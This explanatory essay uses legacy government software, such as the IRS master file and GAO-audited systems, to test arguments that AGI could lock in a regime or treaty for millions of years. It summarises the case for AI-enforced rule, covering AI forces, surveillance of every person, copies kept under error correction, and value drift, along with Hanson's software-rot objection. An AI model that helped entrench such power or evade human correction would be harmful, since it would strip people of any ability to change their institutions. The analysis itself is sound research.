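# Legacy software and digital infrastructure as evidence on how long AI-enforced arrangements would last

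## What a legacy system is and why owners keep one

A legacy system is software or hardware that people still depend on after its technology, its suppliers or the experts who understand it have become scarce. Governments have many of them. *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the 11 federal systems most in need of modernising. They were 23 to 60 years old, and agencies relied on them for work such as tax processing, health care and national security.

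Some researchers argue that advanced AI could preserve and enforce an arrangement for a very long time. An arrangement here is any set of rules or distribution of power that someone wants to last, such as a constitution, a treaty or one group's rule. The digital system that applied the rules to people and institutions might last through inertia, because replacing it would cost too much, or it might fail once nobody maintained it. No digital system has run for centuries, so the evidence has to come from legacy systems that have run for decades.

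A legacy system needs upkeep, which covers repairs, security fixes, new hardware, changes to match new laws, trained staff and the money for all of it. A pension office that buys a new server for a program from 1985 is doing upkeep. Moving the office's records and payments to a new program would be a migration.

Lock-in means that some feature of the world is very likely to stay the same for a very long time. A treaty that its signatories would almost certainly still obey in ten thousand years would qualify. Entrenchment is much weaker. An entrenched system becomes harder to replace over time, as happens when more and more programs use the pension office's records, but it can still end next year.

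A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something still in place ends. The type of ending must be specified, because replacement and breakdown have separate hazard rates. In June 2019, GAO flagged ten critical systems for modernisation, and agencies had finished three by February 2025. If a finished modernisation counts as the end of the old system, the replacement hazard was roughly 6% a year, though this estimate comes from a tiny sample that GAO picked because the systems needed replacing.

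*The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a programmer's report on a product for managing short-term securities, gives the best-known explanation of why old code becomes more expensive to change. It compares shipping first-draft code to going into debt. A little debt speeds up the work, provided the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, every minute spent on the flawed code counts as interest, and enough unpaid debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. Programmers now use the term "technical debt" more broadly, to mean future work created by past shortcuts and accumulated changes, which makes each later change more expensive. Teams take it on in many ways and sometimes for good reasons, as *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, points out. For example, a programmer saves an afternoon by typing a 20% tax rate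 into 300 separate places, but when the rate changes, a colleague has to spend a week updating them.

Official definitions of legacy technology are based on the burden a system creates. Under the UK government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, revised in August 2026, a system counts as legacy if it meets any one of seven criteria, which do not include age but do include lapsed vendor support, too few people who can maintain it, and reliance on another legacy system. South Australia's rule is stricter because it requires a product to be at the end of its supported life and also to be impractical to update, too costly, too risky or a hindrance in some other way. The Audit Office of South Australia's *Review of legacy ICT systems* (2026) applied that rule to 812 applications at nine agencies and found 195 legacy applications, 148 of which were key to the agencies' business.

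Counts like these over-represent old systems that are going badly, because an old program that runs cheaply and safely does not count as "legacy" under the British tests. Stories about sixty-year-old code have the opposite bias, since people rarely write about programs that went out of use after ten years.

### Four things that can last separately

When people say that a digital system has lasted, they may mean the stored copy, the running system, the service it provides or the rule it enforces. For example, a fishing treaty might give each boat a yearly quota and use a program to check every landed catch and refuse a fuel permit to any boat that has gone over. The stored copy is the code and quota records on a disk in an archive. The running system is that code executing on powered machines and receiving new data. The service is the checking of catches. The enforced rule is that boats stop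 fishing when they reach their quota.

Suppose a flood ruins the machine room. The running system is gone, but the archive disk survives, and the service continues because inspectors check catches with pencil and paper for a month. Engineers rebuild the system from the disk. A year later somebody wipes the disk by mistake, and the program keeps running without it. One winter a strike stops all checking, but the crews keep to their quotas because they expect an audit in spring. Finally, the captains find an unwatched cove where they can land fish at night. The system still runs and the daily checks continue without error, but the quotas no longer limit the catch.

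Real outages show the same distinctions. The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) counts 123 critical outages in 2024 at NHS England, which runs England's health service. Staff often switched to paper, so the service continued, though impaired, without the running system. GAO's *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019) reports that a hardware failure at the US State Department in June 2015 halted visa processing for 13 days and left a backlog of 650,000 visas. The rule that travellers need a visa stayed in force while the service was stopped.

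The 2019 audit also shows that a system can be much older than its hardware. One Treasury system was 51 years old, but its oldest hardware was four years old. Somebody must have replaced the machines, probably many times. The program, the service and an organisation willing to keep buying computers lasted half a century.

### The owner's decision

An owner who keeps an old system is often making a reasonable bet. Agencies told GAO that before modernising they weigh the risks, how critical the system is, what it costs and how well it performs. The Department of Veterans Affairs added that for some of its systems, modernising may cost more than carrying on. A simple formula captures most of this:

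Replace when S × T > C + q × L

Here S is the yearly saving from the new system, T is the number of years of savings the owner counts, C is the cost of the migration, q is the chance that the migration fails, and L is the loss if it does.

In an invented example, an old system costs $28 million a year to keep and a modern one would cost $8 million. The old system is therefore 3.5 times as expensive, which is realistic, since the *State of digital government review* found that legacy upkeep often costs three to four times as much as modern alternatives. The yearly saving, S, is $20 million, or $200 million over ten years. The migration costs $150 million and has a 0.2 chance of failing. A failure would cost $400 million, which adds an expected loss of $80 million. The total expected cost of migrating is $230 million, which is more than the saving, so the owner keeps the old system.

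Modest changes to these assumptions would reverse the answer. Migration would be the better choice if the chance of failure were below 12.5%, or if the owner counted twelve years of savings instead of ten. But a 20% chance of failure is not especially pessimistic. The same UK review reports that only 9% of the government's major technology programmes were rated "green", meaning that success was highly likely. These ratings don't measure how often programmes fail, but an owner who read them would not put q near zero.

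The choice of T matters just as much, and it has little to do with the software. Gode, Barua and Mukhopadhyay (1990), in *On the Economics of the Software Replacement Problem*, built a model in which each change tangles the code further, so that the total upkeep bill U(m) for m changes curves upward. A rewrite after m changes costs R(m) and clears the tangle. If the owner expects M changes in all, the full bill is

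U(m) + R(m) + U(M − m)

In this model the best time for a rewrite is before the halfway point M/2, because each added feature is one more thing to rebuild. Over a short horizon, though, a rewrite may never be worth its cost. Suppose for simplicity that U(m) is m² and a rewrite costs 50 at any date, which puts the best time exactly halfway. An owner expecting 8 changes pays 64 without a rewrite and 16 + 50 + 16 = 82 with one, and so should keep the old code. An owner expecting 14 changes pays 196 without a rewrite and 49 + 50 + 49 = 148 with one, and so should rewrite, even though the code and the cost of the rewrite are the same.

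Gode and colleagues attribute short horizons partly to how long the manager expects to stay involved. In the dollar example, a manager who counts only the next five years compares 100 with 230, which makes the choice easy.

The simple formula leaves out interest and the risk of keeping the old system. L also has to include the savings lost when a migration fails. Under the UK's *Guidance on the Legacy IT Risk Assessment Framework*, assessors rate a legacy system by the likelihood and impact of trouble over three years, and that risk belongs on the left-hand side. If the old system had a 10% chance over the decade of a breakdown costing 400, and the new one removed that chance, replacement would be worth another 40. The comparison would then be 240 against 230, and the owner should migrate.

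Owners can also lack the money to replace a system even when the benefits would outweigh the costs. In the South Australian survey, 10 agencies estimated the total cost of upgrading or replacing their legacy systems at A$435 million, and 14 of the 18 agencies had only part of the funding or none.

### Switching costs, and what waiting does to them

Much of C and q consists of switching costs, meaning whatever an owner must pay or risk to leave the present system beyond the price of the new one. The UK government's guidance *Managing legacy technology* lists many such obstacles. Other services depend on the old system in ways that are hard to trace. The data may be in a proprietary format whose structure nobody fully knows. Documentation is missing, experienced staff have left, and supplier contracts restrict when the owner can move. An owner can avoid some of these obstacles by re-hosting,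 which means moving the old program largely unchanged onto new machines, but its tangled dependencies move with it. Most of the UK central government's moves to the cloud have been of this kind.

Switching costs tend to rise the longer an owner waits. The US Social Security Administration had to rehire retired employees to maintain its programs in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. At the Internal Revenue Service, GAO found a shortage of people who knew the old languages, which hampered both the operation and the replacement of the core tax system. The shortage affects replacement because the people who can maintain an old program are also the ones who can explain what it does to those building its successor. Each new connection to the old system is another thing a migration can break, so q rises along with C.

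Upkeep can also use up the money needed to replace a legacy system. Some British public bodies spend 70–85% of their technology budgets on upkeep, according to the *State of digital government review*. Half of the officials surveyed said that money set aside for fixing legacy systems is often spent elsewhere. The driver licensing agency, for instance, had to postpone its modernisation and divert funds to new rules on electric vehicles. As postponed work builds up, the eventual job becomes more complex and more expensive. If an attempt at replacement fails, the organisation has spent the money and still has the old system.

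But an owner can have good reason to delay a rewrite. Chan, Chung and Ho (1994), in *Timing of Software Replacement*, extended the earlier model by letting users' requests for changes grow over time. A rewrite makes each change cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of requests. When requests are growing fast, most of the work comes in later years, when the owner benefits from having fresh code, so the best date for the rewrite can be later. Chan and colleagues also dropped the assumption that a rewrite is instantaneous. The owner has to maintain the old system while the new one is being built, so the rewrite should start earlier than it would under that assumption.

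Waiting raises S as well, because the old system becomes more expensive to keep and works less well. South Australia's child protection department has used the same case-management system since 2009. The Audit Office of South Australia reports that the vendor now gives it only limited support, few staff have the skills to maintain it, and frontline workers enter the same data twice. The department has started a project to replace it.

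There are two predictions about an enforcing system left in place for a long time. The first, entrenchment, is that its rules stay in force because the machinery gets harder to remove every year. The second, decay, is that the machinery needs more and more attention, and the rules lapse when the attention stops. Both can be true of one system, as the dollar example shows if we move it on five years, again with invented figures. The yearly saving from migrating has grown from 20 to 26, or 260 over ten years. But experts have retired and more systems have come to depend on the old one, so a migration now costs 220 and has a 0.3 chance of a failure that would cost 500, for an expected cost of 370. The old system costs more to keep than it did, yet the net advantage of keeping it has grown from 30 to 110.

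The result depends on how fast the saving and the switching cost grow. If the saving had reached 40 a year, it would have totaled 400 and the owner would have migrated. But as long as the switching cost grows faster than the saving, the owner can become less likely to replace the system in any given year, even as the system becomes more likely to break down within a year of losing its staff and budget.

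## Could AI preserve an arrangement indefinitely? The argument and the reply

Old government systems keep going because people maintain them, and people retire, change their minds and run out of money. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could take over that work. By AGI they mean AI advanced enough that somebody could build a system to do any given task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think AGI would let an institution stick to almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

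The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anything so complex could last so long, partly because software rarely does. Programs become tangled as their owners adapt them, and the owners nearly always throw them away eventually.

### From stored values to a lasting institution

The full version of Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) starts with how an institution could store its founders' intentions. A written constitution leaves out most of what its drafters thought, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma that new technology has created. An AGI could question an arrangement's founders at length about hard cases, and the institution could then store the whole AGI and consult it later. If engineers learned to emulate human brains in software, the institution could store the founders' minds too. Error correction would fix small faults in the record, and copies in many places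 would protect it from fires and earthquakes. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy it.

AI systems would also carry out the goal by commanding the institution's forces, gathering its information, generating its power and making its spare parts. Today a ruler has to delegate such jobs to people who also care about their own status and survival. To keep the AI systems pursuing the goal, the institution would test them, reset them to earlier versions and have other AI systems supervise them.

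Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the goals its makers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in would require solving only a fairly easy version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive alignment methods because it could ban any rival AI. The AI's values could also differ slightly from the founders'. For example, an AI system enforcing a weapons ban could judge a few borderline cases differently, provided it stopped every flagrant breach.

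Past regimes fell from causes that AGI might remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years because it lost a world war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Other regimes changed course when a leader died, but an AGI doesn't age, and its copies would survive an assassination. Coups succeed when soldiers or police join in or stand aside, which loyal AI forces would not do.

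The evidence on how much succession matters is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite the researcher Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging, and immortality alone would do little to prolong a regime.

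The institution would rely on numbers and surveillance to guard against a general uprising. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could afford an AI watcher for every human, since renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. Surveillance that thorough would therefore require cheaper computing and a much richer world. This isn't a wild assumption, since by the estimates they cite, the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. They also suspect that much less surveillance would be enough.

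### The conditions

The claim about millions of years holds only if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is feasible, but mostly leave aside how likely it is. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution that they couldn't later change. The technology may also arrive well after the first AGI. On the other hand, they allow that a world with immortal people and no inventions left to make might become stable without great effort or planning.

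They consider the arguments about storing information and fending off attackers solid. They are less sure that AI systems would keep pursuing the intended goal. Although they know of no convincing objection, they can't rule out every source of change. In the fishing treaty example, they are more confident that the stored copy would survive than that AI systems would keep holding boats to their quotas.

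They are especially confident that an arrangement could last millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could manage that without changing or expanding at all. Lasting trillions of years would mean leaving Earth, possibly meeting aliens with stronger armies, and surviving changes in the universe over that time. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could last that long.

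### Copies, votes and repairs

Suppose the treaty's managers keep three copies of a single yes-or-no entry, which records whether a certain boat may fish, and go by the majority. Each copy has a 0.01 chance of going bad in any year. Once a year a technician compares the copies and corrects any that disagrees with the other two. The vote then fails only if at least two copies go bad in the same year, which has a probability of

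3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Over 69 years that comes to about 2%. The probability that a single copy would have gone bad by then is about one half (1 − 0.99⁶⁹).

Suppose nobody makes the repairs. If each copy is bad with probability p, the vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p reaches one half, in year 69, this probability is also one half, so three copies are no more reliable than one. After that they are less reliable, because most of the copies are probably bad and the majority decides the vote.

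| Chance of a wrong answer by | One copy | Three copies, no repairs | Three copies, yearly repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Year 69 | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| Year 200 | 87% | 95% | 6% |

Most of the protection comes from the technician's repairs. Extra copies help much only while the repairs continue, so long-term storage depends on upkeep. With yearly repairs, keeping five copies reduces the yearly chance of failure to about 1 in 100,000. With three copies, checking every month instead of every year reduces the yearly chance of failure about twelvefold.

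Engineers can protect data more efficiently than by storing whole copies. A theorem in information theory implies that, for long enough messages, extra storage proportional to the message's length can make the chance of error arbitrarily small. Calculations also need protection, and the simplest method is to run each step on several machines and pass on the most common result. The extra work per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion doubles it.

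These methods can preserve data for very long periods. Suppose each stored bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, and a computer keeps five copies of every bit and repairs them daily. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data would then have about a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without an error, provided someone supplied electricity and new hardware throughout.

These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a 0.001 chance each year of an event that ruins every copy at once, such as a faulty update sent to all the sites. For the three copies with yearly repairs, the chance of failure over 69 years rises from 2% to nearly 9%. Adding a thousand more copies would not bring it below about 7%. For a 99% chance of lasting a million years, the institution would have to keep the yearly chance of any such event below about 1 in 100 million.

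Finnveden and colleagues think it is fair to assume that small hardware faults occur independently, but not larger disturbances. Distance between sites helps against earthquakes but not against a flaw that every site shares, as in a US air traffic control outage where the backup had the same fault as the main system. Identical copies of an AI system would share all their bugs, and an input that fooled one would probably fool the rest. When considering how an outsider might bring the institution down, Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty, because a hack might do worldwide damage where power is centralised but only local damage where it is not.

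### Drift

Error correction also gives no protection against what the paper calls "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". An AI system that enforces a rule has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns may change its aims or how it interprets the rule. Because of this drift, the rule it enforces can move away from the one the founders wrote, even if every stored bit and every calculation is correct.

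Suppose the treaty limits each boat to 100 tonnes of wild fish a year, and an AI system enforces it. A company breeds cod in tanks, releases them into the sea and catches them two years later. The system classifies them as farmed, which is reasonable. Another company releases its cod when they are only a week old. A third only feeds wild shoals and argues that feeding is farming. Each ruling follows sensibly from the one before, but after forty of them the limit covers almost no fish, even though the archive still holds a perfect copy of the treaty. A vote among three copies of the AI system would not have prevented this if all three had learned from the same rulings.

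The danger depends partly on how an AI system represents its goals. If engineers could keep the goal in a separate component, such as a formula that scores outcomes, the system might learn new facts without changing its goal. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and Finnveden and colleagues can't rule out that an AGI's values would be too. Even a separate goal has to refer to things like "wild fish", and its meaning may change if the system's concept of a wild fish changes.

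It can also be hard to tell drift from good judgement. If the cod died out and the fleet turned to squid, a quota on squid might be what the founders would have wanted, or a power they never granted. An institution that put preventing drift above everything else could avoid such questions by refusing to explore new ideas or technologies and stopping everyone else from doing so. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values could survive this way, as long as nobody was free to discover the incoherence. This might harm the institution later, since a civilisation that stopped inventing too early could never leave Earth.

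### Hanson's reply

Software can also decay with its data intact and its purpose unchanged. In the essay *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson describes how programmers make haphazard changes to a program as its owners want new features and as the hardware and customers around it change. These changes link parts of the program that used to be separate, adding to its technical debt until it hardly changes at all. Programmers can "refactor" the program, reorganising the code without altering what it does, but Hanson thinks this restores flexibility only for a while. In the end, owners almost always replace a large system with one written from scratch.

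In a program of 200 parts where each part is linked to two others, a programmer who changes one part must check two more. If years of patching raise each part's links to 40, the same change means checking a fifth of the program. Error correction and backups can't prevent this problem, called software rot, because the added links are part of the program they preserve.

Hanson believes that laws, firms and empires age in much the same way. Legal codes grow more complex and interdependent, and now and then a ruler such as the Roman emperor Justinian orders a simplification. An AI-run institution that kept adapting would seem to face the same problem, though the essay is about world government and doesn't discuss AGI.

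Hanson's evidence is uneven. The research he cites on firms found that their chance of dying does not depend on their age, although older firms grow more slowly. Firms may therefore become less flexible without becoming more likely to die. He later added a 2023 study of premodern states, which he takes to show that they did decay with age. He gives no figures on how often owners discard large software systems or how long they wait to do so. The 51-year-old Treasury system in GAO's 2019 audit suggests that the wait can be long.

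Hanson's software evidence also concerns only running systems, while Finnveden and colleagues care most about the goal those systems serve. A rule could last through many generations of software if each new version enforced it faithfully.

Hanson also applies the argument directly to AGI in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*. In that book, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AGI could fix one group's values in place for as long as civilisation lasts, partly because software can be copied for ever. Hanson replies that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, yet their values often change greatly. He says that software, though immortal in the same sense, "consistently rots". He also doubts that engineers will be able to keep an AGI's values separate from everything else it learns. *AGI and Lock-in* lists Hanson's review among earlier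 discussions. The paper's precautions against drift bear on his doubt about values, but it doesn't address software rot.

An earlier exchange was about competition. Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes about the long-term effects of AI, had argued that advanced technology could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he responded to criticism of this argument on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. He agreed that military competition was the source of change most likely to persist. But he said it might still end if one power gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers divided up the galaxy and agreed not to encroach on each other, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack.

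Competition forces institutions to adapt. An institution with a dangerous neighbour has to keep changing its weapons and the software that runs them, so it can't protect its code from rot by leaving it alone.

### Can a system escape rot?

Hanson allows for some exceptions. He asks whether keeping a system very simple and modular would be enough. He accepts that programmers have sometimes stopped a program from ageing, mostly where the program was small, its surroundings were stable or its owners put enormous effort into redesign. An AI enforcing an arrangement might exploit any of these conditions.

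Hanson's process begins with adaptation, so a system that never adapted should not become tangled, but its surroundings would still change. Chips wear out, and manufacturers stop making old designs. Engineers can run the software on an emulator, a program that imitates the old machine, but someone has to maintain the emulator. Keeping the rule effective is harder than keeping the software running. Suppose the treaty's system punishes boats by denying them fuel permits, and the fleet switches to batteries. The system will keep denying permits that no one needs, and the rule will stop having any effect, even though the software still works.

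An institution with enough power could instead keep its surroundings from changing, for example by banning electric boats. A world that never changed would create little need for patches, so rot gives no strong reason to doubt the claim about millions of years of stagnation. But a fisheries agency can't ban batteries, and an institution that could would need control over technology everywhere. It would have to gain that control while AI was changing the world very quickly. Nature would also keep changing, since fish stocks move and germs evolve. People who disliked the rule would keep looking for ways around it, and the institution would have to adapt to their tricks or watch everyone closely enough to prevent them.

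Even Hanson thinks a sufficiently competent government might hold off rot. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that world governments of the existing types probably wouldn't last long. He is more worried about one that used futarchy, his own proposal, in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets select the policies. If its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible, he thinks it might be quite effective at preventing rivals from rising.

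The remaining option is to rewrite the software. The owners of today's legacy systems put this off because they lack money and because few people still understand the old code. If AI made programming labour cheap, both obstacles would shrink. Hanson suspects that preventing rot is always expensive, and that the species which stay adaptable over eons have given up a lot to do so. Finnveden and colleagues expect a society with AGI to be extraordinarily rich, in which case it could afford to prevent rot.

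Even a cheap rewrite might change the rule by mistake. Suppose the institution rewrites its software every 30 years, and each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving the rule exactly. After 1,000 years and 33 rewrites, the rule has a 72% chance of being intact. After a million years, it has practically no chance. To give the rule a 99% chance of lasting that long, the institution would need to keep the chance of a mistake in each rewrite below about 1 in 3 million.

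This is too pessimistic if the institution still has the original rule and checks each new version against it, because programmers could then correct one rewrite's mistake in the next. Only a mistake that stopped the institution from noticing or wanting to fix the problem would be permanent, and an error in the checking program might do that. Programs are also much harder to check than files. A technician can compare two files bit by bit, but two programs may agree on every test and still differ on a case nobody tested.

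### Later work and the need for a falling hazard rate

Much of the more recent research on lock-in concerns how it would begin. *Here Are The Pathways*, a 2026 overview by the founder of Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in risks, covers routes such as AI-assisted coups and the gradual loss of human influence. It defines lock-in as some feature of the world staying stable for centuries or longer, a definition it describes as vague and hard to put into practice. How far legacy software can serve as evidence depends heavily on the timescale. The sixty-year-old programs still running today would need to last five times as long to match a 300-year lock-in, and nearly 17,000 times as long to match one of a million years.

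MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a single dominant power might lock in a constitution. The power would train an AGI to understand and enforce the text, give that AGI authority over the AI systems that serve as soldiers and police, and store copies in several places. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. Verification would require understanding the inner workings of AI systems much better than anyone does now. MacAskill considers it reasonably likely that one power or alliance will dominate the world in the decades after AGI arrives.

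He is wary of locking in anything too specific. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that permanently locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that nobody can see yet. Founders who agreed with him would leave room for amendments. But a system that accepts amendments has to adapt, which brings back the conditions in which software rots.

The 2025 essay also explains how a regime could last indefinitely even if its leaders could at first secure their position for only ten years. They could use those years to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

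Seventeen such periods, each twice as long as the last, add up to about 1.3 million years. If the regime had a 95% chance of surviving each one, it would have a 42% chance of surviving them all. A regime that faced a constant 5% risk of ending in every decade would have less than a 1% chance of lasting even 1,000 years. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on the regime's hazard rate continuing to fall, roughly halving each time the period doubles. The leaders might manage this by continuing to invest in better surveillance and more reliable AI. Rot would work against this, because software that grows harder to change each decade would make the regime slower to deal with new threats.

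## Government payments: the US tax master file and state unemployment systems

Hanson expects a program to become harder to change the more its owners adapt it. The Individual Master File, which holds individual US taxpayers' accounts, is a long test of that claim. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run it since the 1960s. The agency has changed it as tax law changes and has spent decades trying to replace it. Unemployment offices in most states also relied on decades-old code in spring 2020, when claims surged and Congress rewrote the benefit rules.

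### What the master file does

A privacy assessment that the IRS (2026) approved in May describes the master file as a set of batch programs, which process stored records in bulk without user input. Overnight, the programs prepare incoming returns, payments and corrections, post them to people's accounts and work out the results, such as refunds. For example, if a woman owes $9,000 in tax and her employer has withheld $10,000, the master file records both amounts and calculates that she has overpaid by $1,000. If she still owes $300 from an earlier year, her refund is $700.

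The results go to the systems that issue refunds and notices, and to many others. The assessment lists more than two dozen connections, including those to the Census Bureau and the Social Security Administration. Government Executive (2026) reports that the master file interacts with hundreds of IRS applications.

Federal News Network describes new computers running old code, including about 200,000 lines in assembly language. Each line of assembly stands for roughly one basic operation of a particular kind of processor, such as fetching a number from memory or comparing two numbers. A rule that cuts a credit by $50 for every $1,000 of income above $200,000 can be written in a modern language in a line or two that mention income and credit by name. In assembly it might take a dozen lines, and a reader has to know already that the number at a certain place in memory is somebody's income. Other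 parts of the master file were in COBOL, which is wordier and easier to read.

The IRS has to update this code for each year's tax law before people start filing. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed in July 2025, created or changed many tax benefits, and the IRS had only about six months to revise its forms and programs before the filing season opened on 26 January 2026. *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026), a report by the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), checked six of the new or altered rules that screen electronic returns for errors and found that all six worked. By the end of February the IRS had processed 50.9 million of the 51.5 million returns it had received.

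Paper returns went less well. Programmers did not finish the code for them until mid-February, and 630,000 paper returns were waiting at the end of that month, compared with 330,000 a year earlier. But people filed only about 1% of returns on paper, so this barely affected the service as a whole.

### Three attempts to replace it

The IRS had tried to replace the master file before its present programme began. An overhaul called Tax Systems Modernization cost billions of dollars before the agency gave up on it in the late 1990s. Starting in 2004, its successor, the first Customer Account Data Engine, took over some of the simpler returns, while the rest stayed on the master file.

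The current programme, Customer Account Data Engine 2, began in 2009. It is meant, among other things, to convert the master file's assembly code into Java, which many more programmers know. In April 2016 the IRS set up a project within it, the Individual Tax Processing Engine, to convert the two most complex programs, which post transactions to accounts, settle the balances and analyse the results.

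TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024) explains how the IRS tested the new Java programs, which had to produce the same output as the assembly programs. Testers ran large volumes of tax data through both and sorted the mismatches into three groups. Some were mistakes in the Java. Others came from faulty logic or inconsistent data in the old master file. The third group were "acceptable differences", which the IRS decided to leave alone as long as further tests showed no harm to the systems that use the output.

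An institution trying to keep a rule unchanged through a software rewrite would need this sort of test, and the IRS's experience suggests that it is workable but leaves gaps. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, and the testers could not cover everything in time. Under the schedule as of late 2023, the new engine would have gone live before the IRS had fully tested end-of-year processing.

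The new engine was also too slow. Its contract allowed three hours for a run, but in October 2023 a run was taking 4.6 hours. The team fixed this by using four of the mainframe's partitions instead of two. Defects took longer to fix. The IRS had required the engine to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before it could run alongside the old system on live work. By September 2023 the team knew it would miss this target. In November the chief information officer approved an April 2024 start for the parallel run anyway, with the team fixing defects as it went.

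The IRS planned to launch the engine in January 2025, just before the filing season. It did not plan to run the engine in parallel with the old system during a peak, so the engine would have faced its first seasonal peak in live use. The IRS decided to wait until the season was over. It estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million, according to the TIGTA report cited in Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The delay may well have been worth the cost, because a failure in February could have held up tens of millions of refunds.

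The engine went into production in mid-2025, nine years after the project began. Tax law kept changing during that time, so the team was copying a program that other programmers were still updating. John Koskinen, a former IRS commissioner, compared the work to having to "fix your plane while in flight" (Nextgov/FCW, *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says*, 2024). The IRS also had to maintain the same rules in both assembly and Java, because it needed the assembly version ready in case the Java failed.

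Funding was unstable too. In 2022 Congress gave the IRS $79.4 billion to spend on improvements of all kinds over about a decade. By March 2025 it had taken back more than half, leaving $37.6 billion, according to TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025). That same month the IRS closed the office that oversaw its modernisation and put 48 senior technology employees on leave. More than half of them were key managers or people it had recruited for their expertise in the restructuring. The IRS also began reassessing its technology projects. Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is evaluating its tech investments and modernization* (2025) quotes an official who said the move away from the old languages had begun a decade earlier, because fewer and fewer people knew them.

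### Where the master file stands in late 2026

The master file is still in service, now partly in Java. The IRS's *Capital Investment Plan*, a budget document from spring 2026, gives the fullest account and reports that the two big converted programs have run consistently since mid-2025. The agency has also converted several of the earlier steps, which prepare transactions for posting. In fiscal years 2026 and 2027 it aims to finish moving those steps out of assembly and to begin work on the steps that finalise accounts. A further project would replace the nightly runs with processing in near real time. In 2024 the IRS hoped to be able to retire the old master file by fiscal year 2028, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Digital Modernization*, but the capital plan's section on tax accounts gives no retirement date.

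The same part of the plan shows spending of $194 million on development and $98 million on operation and maintenance in fiscal year 2025, including business tax accounts. Upkeep is therefore about a third of the total, compared with 70–85% at some British public bodies. But this understates the IRS's upkeep, because the mainframes come under another heading, which cost $400 million that year for the whole agency.

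The plan's main reason for the conversion is that too few people know the old languages, and many of those who do are old enough to retire. Some inside the agency doubt that AI will soon make up for the shortage. One employee told Government Executive that managers expect AI to convert old systems "super quickly" but have not yet supplied the right tools. Moore and DelBene (2025), two members of Congress, wrote to the IRS to ask how AI conversion would affect the accuracy of taxpayers' records.

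During 2025 the IRS's workforce fell from over 100,000 to just under 75,000, and its technology department lost 31% of its people, according to MeriTalk. The deputy inspector general warned that the agency might be unable to update its systems for the 2026 season, but it mostly managed. By the end of the season it had processed about 139 million returns, most of them automatically and without trouble, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*. Taxpayers who needed help from a person often struggled to get it.

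This counts against the simplest version of the decay prediction, in which a system fails soon after its keepers leave, but it is only one season. Working software can keep running while the number of people able to fix it shrinks. The shortage shows up when something has to change, as it did with the late code for paper returns. The IRS has not rebuilt its workforce since. It has made more than 4,000 hires this year, but its headcount has hardly moved (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). Some technology executives were only just returning from a long paid leave in September (Heckman, 2026, *‘Nobody knows anything.’ Displaced IRS staff move from one project to another*).

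### Unemployment offices in spring 2020

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance, with its own software. All of the states once used COBOL for it, and 28 still did in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. The number of claims rose from fewer than 1 million in February 2020 to nearly 19 million in April, according to Gelman, Orlando and Patki (2024) in *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption*.

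The rules changed in the same weeks. The CARES Act, which became law on 27 March, added $600 a week to every benefit until the end of July and let people claim for 13 more weeks. It also created a programme for gig workers, contractors and the self-employed, whom the state systems had never covered.

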